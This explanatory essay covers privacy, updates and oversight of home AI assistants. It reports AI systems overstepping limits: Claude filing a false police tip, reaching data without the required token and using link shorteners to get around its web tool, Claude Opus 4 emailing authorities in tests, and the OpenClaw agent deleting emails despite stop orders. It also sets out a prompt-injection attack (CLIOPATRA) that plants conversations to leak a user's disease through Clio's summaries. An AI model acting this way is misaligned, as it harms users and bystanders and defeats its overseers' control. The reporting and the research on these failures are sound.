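
When Google launched Private AI Compute, it promised that nobody else could access personal data, "not even Google", according to The Hacker News' *Google launches Private AI Compute* (2025). Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes many of the same protections as Apple's system. Outside companies operate relays that hide the user's address, anonymous tokens replace the user's identity, and administrators have no shell access. Google discards the data when a session ends, while Apple deletes it after each response.

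The bigger difference is who checks the server. An Apple device compares the server's fingerprint with a public log. In Google's first release, an internal Google service checked each server and gave the approved ones a secret key, and the user's device checked only that the server had the key. Google published fingerprints of its software and had the security firm NCC Group audit the system, but it left outside inspection of the server checks to a later release. Early users of Google's system therefore had to trust Google more than Apple's users have to trust Apple.

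With full on-device processing, there is no server to check, but the home device needs enough computing power to run the model. Google built its cloud system because it wanted larger models to process things like surrounding sound and encrypted messages. A maker can also withdraw on-device processing after the sale, as Amazon did for some Echo owners.

| | What happens to the request | Link to a person | What the provider can still observe |
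|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary servers | The company can read and store it | The user's account | Requests, answers, actions and patterns over time |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The server deletes it after the response | Relay and single-use tokens remove it | Which model a request needs, overall traffic and approved metrics |
| Google's Private AI Compute | The server discards it after the session | A separate server handles device sign-in | Which devices sign in, how much they use the service, and anonymous statistics |
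| On-device processing | It stays on the device | None through the request | Update checks and any fault reports the owner sends |

All four rows concern the model's work. If the assistant then messages the plumber, the messaging service handles the message as usual.

### What the company stops noticing

The man with three questions about his neighbour would be much harder to detect if he used a private cloud. A classifier could still run on the server, because the text is briefly readable there. It could block a question, but it couldn't report who had asked it or compare it with his questions from the week before. The company could stop issuing tokens to his device, but it would have no evidence to justify doing so.

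The company would also find it harder to notice the model's mistakes. Suppose an update makes an assistant confuse contacts who share a first name, so that one message in every 5,000 goes to the wrong person. With a million messages a day, that is 200 errors. On an ordinary service, an engineer could search the logs for messages that users corrected straight away, and perhaps find the fault that afternoon. On a private cloud, she would have to wait for complaints. If one affected owner in 50 complained, she would get four a day, mixed in with complaints about everything else.

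For a speaker that mostly answers questions, the privacy gained is probably worth the provider's loss of visibility. The companies' own staff and storage caused most of the privacy failures of the past seven years, and a wrong answer about the weather rarely hurts anyone. The loss of visibility matters more when the assistant can spend money or unlock a door.

### Substitutes for reading the requests

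A maker can put the classifier on the device, where it checks each request before encryption and can block it. This is uncontroversial as long as the device doesn't report what it finds. In 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with known images of child abuse, and that it would report accounts with enough matches. Security researchers objected that governments could demand searches for other images, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022. Judging whether a sentence overheard at home is a threat is also much harder than matching a known image.

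Another substitute is a log that only the owner holds. Pixel phones list requests to Private AI Compute in their network log, so an owner can at least see when her phone used it. A fuller record of the assistant's actions, kept on the device, would let her work out why it ordered ten water filters, for example, and send the maker only the part of the record about that order. But this works only for mistakes she notices. It doesn't help against misuse, because a man using his assistant to track a neighbour would hold the log himself.

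Outside researchers can inspect the software to establish whether a server deletes data. They can also give it test questions, and might find the fault with first names if they thought to look for it. But they can't tell whether it sent a particular woman's message to the wrong Anna on Tuesday.

Statistics come closer to replacing what the company has lost. Google says it sees only anonymous totals, for example ones protected by differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single person's data has much effect on the result. Formally, for any set of results *S*,

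P(result in *S*, with her data) ≤ *e*^ε × P(result in *S*, without her data),

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. A smaller ε means stronger protection. If each household adds at most one to a count, noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε is enough. With ε = 1, the noise is larger than 5 in either direction less than 1% of the time. A company would easily see that 5,000 households had a message go astray. If one assistant had unlocked a door for a stranger, the count might come out as 0, 1 or 2 whether it had happened or not. A private total shows common faults clearly, but the most dangerous fault may be a rare one.

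### Clio and an attack on it

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, gives analysts descriptions of how people use Claude without showing them the conversations. A small model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions and drops groups that are too small, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. A larger model writes a title and two sentences about each remaining group, and another model grades the result for privacy from 1 to 5, with 3 or above being acceptable.

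A system like Clio could reveal a problem that nobody had thought to count, such as hundreds of people asking how to track someone else's phone. But it has to start from conversations that the company can read, because it only limits what analysts see. Apple's design limits what the company has in the first place. To use Clio's method on a private cloud, the sealed servers would have to keep at least a short description of each conversation until there were enough to group, and Apple's rule of deleting everything after each response doesn't allow that.

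*Clio* (2024) acknowledged that personal details might survive several stages, especially if the stages failed in related ways. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed how an attacker could make that happen. The attacker knows a man's age, gender and one of his symptoms, and wants to learn his disease. The attacker sends Claude many copies of a message containing those details, so that the software groups them with the man's real conversation. Instructions hidden in the message tell the first model to copy the text unchanged and the larger model to include the man's disease in its summary. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker sends 49 copies, so the group reaches the minimum only if it includes the man's conversation.

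Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on a local copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with real chats on other subjects. The attack extracted the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the answers it produced were almost always right. Fewer conversations were vulnerable in a larger collection of 100,000. The model that grades privacy missed major leaks.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it announced a pilot that gave outside researchers access to the system, and reported that independent testers hadn't identified any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers didn't consider that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, might plant conversations. They also accept that an attacker might have to plant millions of conversations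 on the real service. So the attack is a good reason not to call the summaries anonymous, though it is probably a small danger to most users today.

### A false police tip that nobody noticed

A company can keep every transcript and still not notice what its model did. On 18 July 2026, during a test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Although the model had no information about the case, it filled in the tip form with the words "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

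Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about the tip and found it in the site's records, labelled as spam. The site had never forwarded it to them.

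Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites and servers. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data without the required token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. In most cases, it had worked around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic didn't say how many incidents it had found or how many transcripts it had searched, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often this happens.

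The delay had a lot to do with what Anthropic was searching for. Anthropic began its review in July with cybersecurity tests, looking at first for incidents as serious as break-ins to other organisations' systems and only later for milder ones. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for break-ins and found three incidents, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, Anthropic came across a set that the scan had left out, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

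Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years. A company with logs on this scale depends on software to read them, and the software finds mainly what someone has instructed it to look for. The people affected sometimes notice too. The operator of one link-shortening service contacted Anthropic, but in Philadelphia the people who might have complained didn't see the tip because it was labeled as spam.

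Months later, Anthropic could still use the transcripts to establish which model had sent the tip, on what date and during which task. If an assistant on a private cloud had sent it, the company would have had no transcript to search, and the only full record might have been on the owner's device.

A check made when the assistant acts needs no log, so it would also work on a private cloud. Rijo writes that Anthropic says its new monitoring tools blocked every case in its report, although it already knew about those cases. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the tools are reliable. A home assistant could have a simpler check, such as asking its owner before it submits anything to the police.

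### Whether an assistant that overhears violence should call for help

An assistant that can contact the police could report real crimes as well as send false tips. In 2019, people who reviewed Alexa recordings heard what they believed was a sexual assault, too late to stop it, and Amazon told them it wasn't the company's job to intervene. A speaker picks up the sound of an assault as it happens, perhaps in a room where the victim can't reach a phone, which is a strong argument for letting it call someone.

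The main argument against is the number of false alarms. Suppose a million homes have a detector that mistakes a crime drama, a game or a loud argument for an assault once every ten years. That makes 100,000 false alarms a year. If 10,000 real assaults happen within earshot and the detector recognises 80% of them, then

8,000 / (8,000 + 100,000) ≈ 7%

of the alarms are real. Some people would accept a dozen wasted visits to stop one assault. But police who arrive expecting violence can frighten or hurt a family that was watching television, and a violent man who learns that the speaker reported him may take it out on his partner. People might also stop speaking freely at home, including victims who want to talk to a friend before they talk to the police.

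Sending the alert to the owner avoids involving the police by mistake, but the owner may be the attacker. Apple Watches have a better safeguard for hard falls, which is to call emergency services if the wearer doesn't respond. Someone who has tripped can cancel the call, but in an assault the attacker could cancel it too.

Companies already make similar decisions about typed conversations. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its reviewers might refer a case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, and that it wasn't referring self-harm cases. Extending this policy to a couple arguing near a speaker would be a much larger step, because they aren't talking to OpenAI, whereas ChatGPT's users know they are typing to a company's product.

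Models can also act without a policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that, in tests, the model sometimes emailed the press or law enforcement about serious wrongdoing by its users when it had the tools to do so and instructions to take initiative. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information. An always-on speaker has incomplete information when it overhears only part of an argument.

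At present, a home assistant shouldn't call the police on its own judgement. It should call at once when someone asks, and anyone who lives in the home should be able to set a private phrase that makes it call silently, without the owner seeing the setting. On a private cloud, the company's staff couldn't decide whether to call, because none of them can hear the room. So the rule would have to be in the software, where outsiders could inspect it and the household could read it in advance.

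### Meta's reports to the British regulator

A regulator can ask a company to report on its agent while people are using it, rather than wait for a complaint. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse agent had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada before it reached Britain. On 24 November 2026, after the British launch, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) announced that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme.

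In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold said the scheme would let the office scrutinise the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. He also said the ICO had told Meta before the launch that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public includes people whose names and messages reach Muse only because a friend uses it.

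The timing is an improvement, since the ICO can raise a problem while Meta is still changing the product. But the statement doesn't specify what Meta must report, how often, or whether the public will see any of it. Because the scheme is voluntary, Meta could presumably leave without penalty, although British data protection law would still apply. The ICO will also depend on what Meta notices, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can overlook its own agent's actions for months.

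The most useful reports would give the number of unintended actions per million tasks and, for each serious one, the dates when the agent acted, when Meta noticed and when Meta told the people affected. Meta can probably collect this information now, because it may review what people share with its assistant. If it moved Muse to a private cloud, it would have to get most of those figures from users' devices, and the ICO and Meta would need to agree beforehand on what the devices should count.

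## Software updates that change or end a device

If Meta moved Muse to a private cloud, people who already own a Muse Charm would get the change without doing anything. A maker can also make a device it has already sold less private, remove its features, or stop it from working.

### How makers change a device after the sale

An over-the-air update is new software that the maker sends to a device through the internet. The device has to check that it really came from the maker, because otherwise anyone who got into a home's Wi-Fi could replace the software behind the microphone. In simplified form, the maker computes a short fingerprint *h* of the update and signs it with a secret exponent *d*, as Apple does with the tokens for its private cloud:

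*s* = *hᵈ* mod *N*

The device computes the fingerprint of the file it received and installs the file only if the fingerprint equals *sᵉ* mod *N*. The device has stored the public numbers *e* and *N* since it left the factory. If an attacker changes even one character of the update, the fingerprint no longer matches.

Many devices also won't install older versions, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall one with a known flaw. This protects the owner but also prevents her from returning to software she preferred. The signature proves only who made an update, so an update that sends more of her data to the maker still passes the check.

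Makers can also change what a device does by changing a setting on their servers. Engineers often ship a feature switched off and turn it on later, perhaps for 5% of accounts at first and then for everyone. They can remove features the same way. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Amazon is taking away this Alexa feature from Echo speakers* that in October 2026 Amazon disabled the voice commands that control the AUX input, the socket for a wired music player, on four older Echo models. The socket still works, and owners can manage it in the Alexa app. Because Amazon interprets spoken commands on its servers, it can drop a command without installing anything on the speakers.

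Finally, the maker can replace the language model behind the assistant. The speaker still sends audio to the same address, but a different model determines how the assistant responds.

| Change | Can the owner see it? | Can she refuse it? | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-air update | She can usually look up the version number | Usually only by keeping the device offline | Rarely |
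| Server setting | Only if the maker announces it or she notices a difference | Only if the maker gives her a switch | Only if the maker gives her a switch |
| New model | Only if the maker announces it or the answers change | Only if the maker offers a choice | Only while the maker keeps running the old model |

Keeping a speaker offline is hardly a practical way to refuse updates, since most of its functions need the internet. Echo owners can say "Check for software updates", as Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements* explains, but this command only makes an update arrive sooner.

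### The Echo option that Amazon removed

On 14 March 2025 Amazon emailed some Echo owners to say that their speakers would soon stop processing voice requests on the device, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. These owners had turned on an option called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". Amazon ended the option on 28 March, as it began rolling out Alexa+.

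With the option on, an Echo speaker processed voice recordings itself instead of sending them to Amazon's cloud, as Gánem (2025) explains in *Amazon to End Alexa's "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature*. Only the Echo Show 10, the Echo Show 15 and the fourth-generation Echo Dot offered it, and only to Americans who used them in English, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

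Some coverage exaggerated the change. It affected few Echo owners, since nearly all of them were already sending their requests to Amazon, but Popular Science wrote that it would affect all of them. The speakers also still waited for the wake word, so the change did not make them transmit everything in the room.

Amazon said it dropped the option because its new generative AI features rely on cloud processing and because it wanted to concentrate on the privacy tools that customers use most. Fewer than 0.03% of customers used this one. That figure may understate the option's popularity, because it seems to count customers who couldn't have used it. If only 2% of customers had a suitable device and language setting, up to 1.5% of the people who could choose the option did so. That is still a small share, but it is less negligible for a setting that people had to find for themselves.

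The first reason explains why the option couldn't work with Alexa+, but not why Amazon had to remove it for people staying with the original Alexa, which had been running on the same speakers with the option turned on. Amazon presumably didn't want to maintain a separate speech recogniser for so few people. That is an understandable business reason, but some of them may have bought an Echo Dot because it had this option.

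Amazon switched them automatically to "Don't save recordings". Under this setting, the device sends audio to Amazon's servers, and Amazon deletes it after processing the request. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* states that the company keeps the transcripts for 30 days after the last request in a conversation, unless the owner deletes them sooner, and may use them to improve its services.

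With the replacement, Amazon also deletes the account's voice IDs, the profiles that let Alexa tell members of a household apart. Popular Science reports that personalised functions for music, shopping and reminders stop working without them. An owner who wants her speaker to distinguish her from her son therefore has to let Amazon save recordings of them.

"Don't save" is also harder to check than "don't send". Five seconds of uncompressed speech, at 16,000 two-byte samples a second, take up 160,000 bytes, while the text "tell the plumber Thursday works" takes up 31. Even with compression, an owner who monitored her network could probably have noticed if her speaker had started sending audio. She can't see whether Amazon has deleted a recording from a server, though the company's record on deletion before 2022 gives her some reason to want to check.

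The neighbour lost some privacy too. Before 28 March, if the speaker woke by mistake with the old option on, the audio of her remark about the divorce stayed on the device. After that date the audio went to Amazon, which had emailed only the owner about the change.

### Moving everyone to Alexa+

At first, people could choose whether to try Alexa+. By January 2026, Amazon was automatically upgrading members of Prime, its subscription programme. According to Vice (2026), Amazon told them in a message on their devices that the upgrade "won't require any action from you" and that they could return to the original by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". Android Authority reports that they apparently couldn't decline in advance, so anyone who wanted the old Alexa had to reverse the upgrade afterwards.

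Some users wrote in online forums that Alexa+ ignored the spoken command to return to the original Alexa, and a few that it responded by defending the upgrade, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*. Android Authority mentions one who returned to the original Alexa, was "flooded by ads" and gave up. People whose switch worked had little reason to post, so these complaints don't show how often it failed. Still, a spoken exit command works only if the assistant the owner wants to leave understands it.

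Even a successful return to the original Alexa doesn't fully restore the speaker. Joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people make another request without repeating the wake word, and the mode stays on after they leave, according to Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*. If Amazon upgrades the speaker of an owner who has never used the mode, and she then reverses the upgrade, her speaker will listen for another request after each answer, when the next person to talk may be a neighbour. A light shows when this is happening, and she can say "turn off Follow-Up Mode", but she has to know that the setting changed.

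The German journalist Martin Thalberg had used Alexa for years to control his lights, but he tried Alexa+ and went back to the old version after a week, as he describes in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026). He found that Alexa+ was slow and mixed up rooms and devices. Once, when he named a lamp and a brightness, it tried to turn up the heating. This is one household's experience of an early version, but it illustrates the risk of replacing the model. When the old Alexa didn't understand a request, it usually said it didn't know how to help, whereas Alexa+ guessed and could adjust the wrong device.

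By July 2026 Alexa+ was available to everyone in the United States and Canada and in early access in eight other countries, according to Amazon (2025). It costs $19.99 a month without Prime. Stuff (2026) reports that an Amazon executive said 97% of the devices the company had ever shipped could run it. The exceptions include the first two generations of the Echo, which keep the original Alexa. If 3% of the 600 million Alexa devices now in existence can't run Alexa+, about 18 million devices are excluded.

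Those devices give Amazon a reason to keep the original Alexa running, which also helps people who want to return to it. But Amazon's cancellation instructions don't specify how long the original will remain available, and returning to it doesn't restore the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting.

### Ten days' notice for the AI Pin

Humane's AI Pin was a $699 assistant, worn on clothing, that the company once promoted as an alternative to the smartphone. On 18 February 2025, Humane told customers that the Pin would stop working on 28 February, according to The Decoder's *Humane ends its AI pin in ten days, sells technology to HP* (2025). Owners would lose calls, messages, questions to the assistant and cloud storage, but could still check the battery level.

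HP was buying parts of Humane for $116 million (Nolan, 2025, *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*). The deal included the operating system, more than 300 patents and patent applications, and some of the staff, but not the Pin business. Many owners got no refund, according to TechSpot. Someone who bought a Pin when deliveries began in April 2024 could use it for about ten and a half months, at a cost of around $67 a month, excluding the subscription.

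Nearly everything Humane's Pins did depended on the company's servers, so Humane could end them without sending an update. It also planned to delete customers' remaining data and, according to Engadget's *All of Humane's AI pins will stop working in 10 days*, urged them to download what they wanted first. Prompt deletion was good for people whom the Pins had photographed or recorded, but a customer who was on holiday that week could lose her notes.

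Limitless handled a similar sale better when Meta bought it, promising Pendant owners at least another year of support. If makers had to set money aside, such promises would depend less on the buyer's goodwill. If running the servers for one device costs $3 a month, two years of service costs $72, or about a tenth of the Pin's price. A maker could place that sum with an independent trustee for each device it sells, and the trustee would return it gradually while the service ran. Startups would object that this ties up money they need, and some cheap devices might never reach the market. But when a maker can't afford to set aside two years of service costs at the time of sale, its customers bear the risk that the service will end early, and the maker usually doesn't tell them.

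Closing a service can also affect devices that still switch on. A proposed class action filed in July 2026 accuses Amazon of making older Kindle e-readers useless by ending software support and access to digital content (DeRicco, 2026, *Amazon Illegally 'Bricked' Older Kindle Models, Class Action Suit Claims*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

### Face recognition code in Meta's app

Meta's camera glasses depend on the Meta AI phone app, which people have downloaded more than 50 million times. In June 2026 WIRED found that the app contained an unreleased face recognition system, which Meta called NameTag internally. According to WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, NameTag would, when activated, identify people in front of the camera and alert the wearer. Meta had been shipping NameTag's main components since January. In April the company still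 said publicly that it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before introducing any face recognition.

The digital rights group EFF confirmed the finding through static analysis, reading the program's code without running it. The code could turn a picture of a face into a biometric signature, a set of measurements that software can compare with others. It also stored unrecognised faces on the phone, according to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*.

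Meta removed the code in an update on 5 June, one day after WIRED's report (Ars Technica, *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*, 2026). Meta said that the work was exploratory, that it had made no decision about the feature, and that the timing was unrelated to the report. The claim about timing is hard to believe because the code had been in the app for about five months.

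The empty database tables that Hamburg's investigators found in the app may have belonged to the same system. According to PPC Land, the tables were named "face", "face_group", "face_low_confidence_pair" and "face_to_face_group", and the investigators couldn't confirm that face recognition was active. A photo album that groups pictures of the same person could use similar names, but WIRED's discovery makes a link to NameTag more likely. PPC Land also writes that the system could be triggered manually to identify people, and that Meta changed the software in late June. WIRED, which examined the code, described NameTag as not yet enabled, and both WIRED and EFF date its removal to 5 June, so their account is probably more accurate.

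Empty tables are good evidence that the app wasn't recognising faces on that phone at that time, but they reveal little about the following week, because code already installed may need only a settings change to start running. If Meta had designed NameTag to start from its servers, millions of wearers could have gained face recognition without installing anything that day. A person's agreement in March to appear in a friend's video would not have covered being identified by her glasses.

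Outsiders could find NameTag because its code was on people's phones. If Meta had put the whole system on its servers, WIRED and EFF would have had nothing to examine until the feature was in use. On-device processing may keep data local, and here it also helped oversight. Researchers could compare the June update with earlier versions and see what Meta had removed, which they can't do with a model or setting that exists only in Meta's data centres.

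### What the law requires

American law doesn't clearly establish how long a company must support a connected device, according to Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?*. In an earlier case, a company shut down a device it had still been selling 18 months before. The FTC brought no formal action, partly because the company had fully refunded its customers. Humane's sale to HP also raised the question of whether a company that buys only some of a seller's assets takes on the seller's obligations to customers.

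In November 2024, FTC staff published a survey of 184 connected products, from hearing aids to security cameras. For 163 of them, or 89%, the maker's product page didn't say how long the product would receive software updates. The staff warned that this omission could break the law on written warranties, and that advertising a product's features without supporting them for a reasonable time could be deceptive. The survey didn't measure how long makers supported their products.

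Since April 2024, rules under Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act have required makers of connected consumer products to publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, with an end date. The Act sets no minimum length, so a maker can comply by promising one year of updates, but buyers can compare that with a rival's five years.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to set a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. It must be at least five years unless the product has a shorter expected life, and makers must show buyers the month and year it ends. Under the text adopted in 2024, makers have to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are largely exempt unless the maker substantially modifies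 them, so the support rules won't cover most speakers and glasses now in people's homes.

These rules are mainly about security and would have done little about the changes at Amazon or Humane. A maker can supply security fixes for five years and still withdraw a privacy option in the second year. The European law requires a company that is closing down to warn its users beforehand, which Humane did. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services lets consumers leave a contract without charge if a change to the service harms them more than slightly. However, it generally doesn't cover software sold as part of a device, and cancelling a contract doesn't restore the features a speaker has lost.

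### Why makers force updates

Security is a strong reason to install some updates without asking. Once a maker publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw, then attack devices that don't have the fix yet. Suppose a million speakers need one. If they install it automatically at some point over four days, each is exposed for two days on average, which makes 2 million speaker-days. If owners have to approve it, perhaps half do so after an average of ten days and the rest ignore the request for 90 days:

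500,000 × 10 + 500,000 × 90 = 50 million speaker-days.

That is 25 times the exposure. Other people are also at risk, because an attacker who takes over the owner's speaker can listen to her son and the neighbour, or use it to attack other people's computers. She has a weaker claim to refuse a security fix than to refuse a new voice.

But automatic updates also let the maker change anything else in the product's software. Meta has used them to make the recording light on its glasses harder to tamper with, and also to ship NameTag to wearers' phones. If owners learn that updates take away features they paid for, some will block all updates, and their devices will become less secure. Makers who bundle unwelcome changes with security fixes therefore weaken the best argument for forcing updates on owners.

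The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to provide security updates separately from updates that change functions, where technically feasible. Where automatic security updates are suitable, they must be on by default, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. The Act doesn't require makers to ask users before changing how a device uses data.

### Separating security fixes from changes in data use

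A maker could do this by keeping a permission list on the device that answers five questions:

1. When do the microphones, cameras and other sensors run?
2. What data leaves the device, and who receives it?
3. How long does the maker keep the data, and what may it use the data for?
4. Whom may the device identify?
5. Which actions may the assistant take without asking?

A change that would widen any of the answers takes effect only after the owner agrees, whether it is an over-the-air update, a server setting or a new model. Everything else installs automatically, including security fixes and changes that make the device collect less. The rule depends on what a change does, because a maker could call almost anything a security improvement.

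For the Echo change of March 2025, Amazon would have had to ask permission from an owner whose list doesn't allow sound to leave her speaker. If she refused, the speaker would go on recognising speech with its old software and receive security fixes until a support date that Amazon had announced when it sold the speaker. After that date she could let it send recordings or give up voice control. Amazon wouldn't have to maintain an old recogniser forever, and she would have known when she bought the speaker how long the option would last.

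The same rule would require her agreement before the speaker upgrades to Alexa+, partly because the upgrade turns on Follow Up Mode. The speaker would save her settings first, so that leaving Alexa+ would turn the mode off again.

A small program on the speaker could enforce the first two answers by blocking any sound that the list doesn't allow to leave the device. But the maker writes that program and could change it in an update. To guard against this, the speaker could reject any change to the program that isn't signed by both the maker and an independent laboratory, and the maker could publish each version in a public log like Apple's. The speaker can't enforce the third answer, because the maker keeps the data on its own servers. The owner would still need auditors and the law to enforce that one.

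Engineers would object to the number of versions. With five separate yes-or-no choices, a maker would have to test 32 combinations, and with ten, 1,024. It could avoid this by combining the choices into two packages, an older one and a current one. Amazon already runs the original Alexa alongside Alexa+, so two versions are feasible for a company of its size, though a startup might struggle.

The case is harder when the old speech recogniser has a dangerous flaw that the maker can fix only by moving recognition to the cloud. The maker should be able to turn the recogniser off at once, because that reduces what the speaker does, but it should not send sound to the cloud until the owner agrees. Until then, the speaker would stop taking requests and explain why. This could harm an owner who relies on the speaker to call for help after a fall, so the maker should offer a way to approve emergency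 calls in advance, even if they need the cloud.

The design protects bystanders less well. If glasses need only their wearer's permission to recognise faces, the people she looks at have no say. So her agreement shouldn't be enough for the fourth question. The device should identify only people who have enrolled themselves and immediately discard measurements of any other face.

A new model can also behave differently without widening any of the five answers. Thalberg's speaker, for example, already had permission to control both the lamp and the heating. To help owners deal with such changes, the maker could record the model's version beside each action and let them return to the previous model for 30 days. Suppose a household gives 20 commands a day, and the rate of wrong actions rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The owner would see about six mistakes in 30 days instead of fewer than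 one, so she would probably notice. But if the new model unlocked the front door by mistake once in 100,000 commands, she could expect to wait almost 14 years for the first error. She can check whether the lights work by trying the new model herself, but for locks and payments the maker has to run large tests before it changes the model, and the assistant should keep asking for confirmation afterwards.

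## An always-on agent that did not stop when told

Requiring an assistant to ask before acting protects its owner only while the assistant follows that rule. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described on X how an AI agent on her home computer had started clearing out her email, although she had told it to wait for her approval. She sent three orders to stop from her phone, but none worked. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote.

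The agent, OpenClaw, trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts, including a screenshot of the conversation. She asked the agent what was going on at 6:00 p.m., then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands throughout, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone.

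Nearly all the evidence comes from Yue herself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on a single Business Insider report about her posts. But she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her, and OpenClaw's documentation explains how it could have happened. Some retellings exaggerate. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told a conference in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". But the commands in the screenshot skipped recent messages and a list of emails to keep, and they moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally holds them for 30 days.

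### OpenClaw and the computers people bought for it

OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that connects a language model to its owner's computer and accounts. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes three components: prompts that set how the agent behaves, a connector to services such as email and Telegram, and a timer that lets it start work on its own schedule, without being asked. Its developers published the first code in November 2025, and by mid-February about 600 people had contributed to it, as Willison noted a week before Yue's posts.

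OpenClaw runs on an ordinary laptop, but many people bought a Mac mini, Apple's smallest desktop computer, just to run it. Eadicicco gives several reasons in *The hottest Apple product right now isn’t what you think*. A separate computer holds only the files its owner chooses to put on it. It needs no screen or keyboard, because people send the agent instructions from a messaging app on their phones. It was also fairly cheap, at $599, and people can run a model on it without sending data to anyone. One investor and his roommate each keep a Mac mini running in their kitchen.

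The privacy benefit is smaller when OpenClaw uses a model on a company's servers, such as OpenAI's, because the model reads the owner's email there. A separate computer also gives little protection once the owner connects the agent to her real inbox, because the agent can delete her messages from any machine.

In spring 2026, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, partly blamed a shortage of Mac minis on demand from people who wanted to run AI agents and similar tools (Ars Technica, *Apple may take "several months" to catch up to Mac mini*, 2026). He also blamed a limited supply of processors, and Apple raised the starting price to $799 by dropping the $599 version (Fortune, 2026). By November, Apple was naming OpenClaw on the Mac mini's product page and suggesting that customers create agents for "running a household".

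### How the instruction disappeared

Yue had tried the agent for weeks on what she called a toy inbox. Then she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that this condition existed only as a sentence in the chat.

The model's context window, the text it can take in at once, holds both the chat and the emails the agent reads. When the window is nearly full, OpenClaw replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary and leaves recent messages unchanged, according to OpenSkyNet's *Compaction*, a separate project's copy of the documentation. Yue's large inbox triggered this step, called compaction. She reported that the agent lost her instruction in the process, though it evidently kept the request to clean up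 the inbox.

Her earlier test could hardly have revealed the problem. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (pieces of text, each a little less than a word) and the average email takes up 500. A toy inbox of 50 emails uses 25,000 tokens, so compaction never happens, no matter how often the test is repeated. A real inbox fills the window after 400 emails, so the agent could fail the first time it works through one.

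When OpenClaw compacts a conversation, it keeps the full history on disk and changes only what the model sees next. Yue's condition was therefore probably still in a file on the Mac mini when the agent violated it.

After the incident, the agent added her request to its memory file as a permanent rule. This helps because the file survives compaction, but there are stronger places to put such a rule.

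| Where the rule is | Does compaction threaten it? | Does it depend on the model obeying? |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the chat | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's memory file | No | Yes |
| A check in ordinary code that blocks deletion until the owner approves | No | No |
| Read-only access to the inbox | No | No, because the agent has no means of deleting anything |

Yue had asked only for suggestions, so read-only access would have been enough. But she would have had to set it up, then change it whenever she wanted the agent to act on a suggestion. Typing a condition into the chat is much easier, so people will keep doing it. Yue called her error a "rookie mistake", but an assistant that accepts the instruction "wait for my approval" should turn it into a check in code or tell the owner that it can't guarantee it will wait.

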